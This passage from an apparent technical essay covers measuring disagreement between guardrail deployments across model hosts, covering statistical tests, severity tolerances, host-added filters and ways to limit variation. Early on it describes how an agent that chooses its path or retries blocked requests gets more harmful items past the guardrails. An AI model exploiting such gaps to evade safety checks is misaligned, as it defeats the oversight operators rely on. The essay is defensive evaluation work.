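| A blocks | 920 | 30 |
| A misses | 30 | 20 |

The two deployments disagree on 60 items, but a dashboard of block rates would show no difference because both block 95%. In total, 80 items get past at least one deployment. If each deployment guards a separate path, an agent that can choose its path can get all 80 through. Even if a load balancer picks a deployment at random for each request, an agent that retries each blocked item once will get an average of 65 through, made up of the 20 that both deployments miss and three quarters of the other 60.

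The standard test for paired verdicts is McNemar's, which ignores the items on which A and B agree. If b items get past only A and c get past only B, it calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A split of 40 and 20 gives 6.67, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the two deployments had equal miss rates. The split here is 30 and 30, which gives zero. The test correctly finds no difference in miss rates, but it cannot show whether the deployments are interchangeable.

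That requires the disagreement rate, which is 6% here, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.7% to 7.6%. Testers should also run each deployment against itself. If A changes its verdict on five items between two runs, most of the 60 disagreements come from differences between the deployments. If A changes its verdict on 55, the choice of deployment explains little of the disagreement, and the guardrail itself is unstable. Instability is also a gap in enforcement, because a request that a guardrail blocks 90% of the time has a 41% chance of getting through at least once in five tries.

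Two guardrail models can produce the same totals while disagreeing on individual responses. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 labelled the same 200 responses and disagreed on 14, seven in each direction. The paper concludes that WildGuard is not systematically biased relative to Llama Guard 3. That is reasonable for a study of average refusal rates, but swapping one model for the other would change the verdict on 7% of these responses.

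Raw agreement can also mislead when most items have the same verdict. A and B agree on 94% of items, but two unrelated guardrails that each blocked 95% would agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value is 0.37 for A and B, but 0.84 for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, whose sample had a more even mix of verdicts. Testers should also count harmless items separately, or differences in false alarms will make the results harder to interpret.

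### Setting a tolerance by severity

It is better to sort the items by the harm a miss would do and set a limit on disagreement for each group, because a single limit would give a missed insult the same weight as a missed leak of medical records. The organisation should compare each limit with the upper end of the group's confidence interval, because a small sample can show little disagreement by chance. The table divides the 60 disagreements among three groups.

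| Severity | Items | Disagreements | Top of 95% interval | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 6 | 12.5% | 1% | no |
| Moderate | 300 | 14 | 7.7% | 5% | no |
| Minor | 600 | 40 | 9.0% | 10% | yes |

The moderate group fails even though its measured rate, 4.7%, is below the limit. Testing more items might show whether its true rate is also below the limit. The severe group was too small to pass, whatever its result. If testers find no disagreements in n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 items with no disagreements, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

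A person should examine every severe disagreement, whatever the totals. The organisation also needs a separate limit on misses, because the 20 items that both deployments miss do not count as disagreements.

### Filters and prompts that the host adds

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists "safety wrappers", quantization and context windows among the things that vary between hosts of the same open model. An organisation that moves from a developer's own service to a cloud reseller may therefore gain or lose a filter without changing its code.

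An extra filter can hide a weaker guardrail. Suppose the guardrail model misses 80 of 1,000 harmful items at the reseller, but the reseller's filter stops 30 of those. The combined block rate is 95%, the same as at the developer's service. If the reseller later relaxes its filter, the misses rise from 50 to 80 even though the guardrail model hasn't changed.

A host's filter can also reject a request before the guardrail model reads it, because a request to classify a threatening message has to include the message. The same request may then return "unsafe" from one host and an error from the host that filtered it. A caller that blocks only on the word "unsafe" will let the threat through when it gets the error. Test records should therefore distinguish a verdict from the model, a rejection by the host's filter and a failed call.

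Added prompts are harder to see, but hosts usually charge for them. Parikh compared how many input tokens different hosts billed for the same message. Nineteen of 95 endpoints billed more than was usual for their model, which suggests added text or a different template. At one Kimi K2.5 endpoint, almost all of the surplus disappeared when the caller sent a system prompt, so the caller's prompt had probably replaced a default one. At two others, the surplus remained. The check costs almost nothing but is incomplete, because five models gave the current date even though no tokens had been billed for supplying it.

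### Four ways to limit the variation

| Method | Main cost | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One central guardrail service | a network call for every check, and capacity for all traffic | an outage or a fault affects every path |
| Pinned versions and templates | upkeep, and slower adoption of fixes | the host changes something that the pin doesn't cover |
| Deterministic inference | slower answers | results can still differ on other hardware or software |
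| Fixed cases rerun at every host | model calls, and people's time to review changes | a change goes unnoticed until the next run, or affects no test case |

Of the four options, only a central service removes all differences between hosts. Its verdicts can still vary with load, and some organisations cannot send all their data to one place.

Pinning has to cover the weights, compression, template, date, threshold, sampling settings, maximum length and server software. The template alone can matter a lot. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using Kimi K2 only with templates updated after a particular revision. Customers of an outside host often cannot pin or even see these things. OpenAI offers a "system_fingerprint" field to help track changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), but Zhu and Zhang found that the field did not predict whether answers would be stable.

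In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 with the better deterministic version. *DiFR* (2025) explains that exact comparison works with deterministic inference if the model, software and device stay the same, but comparing hosts with different equipment still requires statistics. Deterministic inference is most useful for investigating incidents, because an engineer can reproduce a disputed verdict. It also reproduces wrong verdicts, so a harmful request that gets through once will get through every time.

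Almost any organisation can afford to rerun fixed cases, as Parikh's whole audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. The cases should come from the organisation's own policy, because *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that whether a host is good enough depends on the task and changes over time. It helps to keep one set of severe cases with clear answers, where any change needs a response, and another set of cases close to the threshold, which give early warning of changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, and detects subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of other methods.

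Running each case several times separates unstable verdicts from differences between hosts.

```python
for case in cases:
    runs = {host.name: [host.verdict(case) for _ in range(10)] for host in hosts}
    if any(len(set(verdicts)) > 1 for verdicts in runs.values()):
        report(case, "unstable", runs)
    elif len({verdicts[0] for verdicts in runs.values()}) > 1:
        report(case, "hosts differ", runs)
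```

A dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so some prompts should be new each time. A stronger check is possible if the host cooperates. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to verify the computation behind a small share of requests, which reduces the number of requests a server can handle by less than 1%.

For most organisations, the best arrangement is probably a central service with pinned settings, with a fixed set of test cases run on that service and on any host that has to stay separate. If part of a policy can be stated exactly, as the e-mail rule can, ordinary code should enforce that part, so that only the rest depends on the model.
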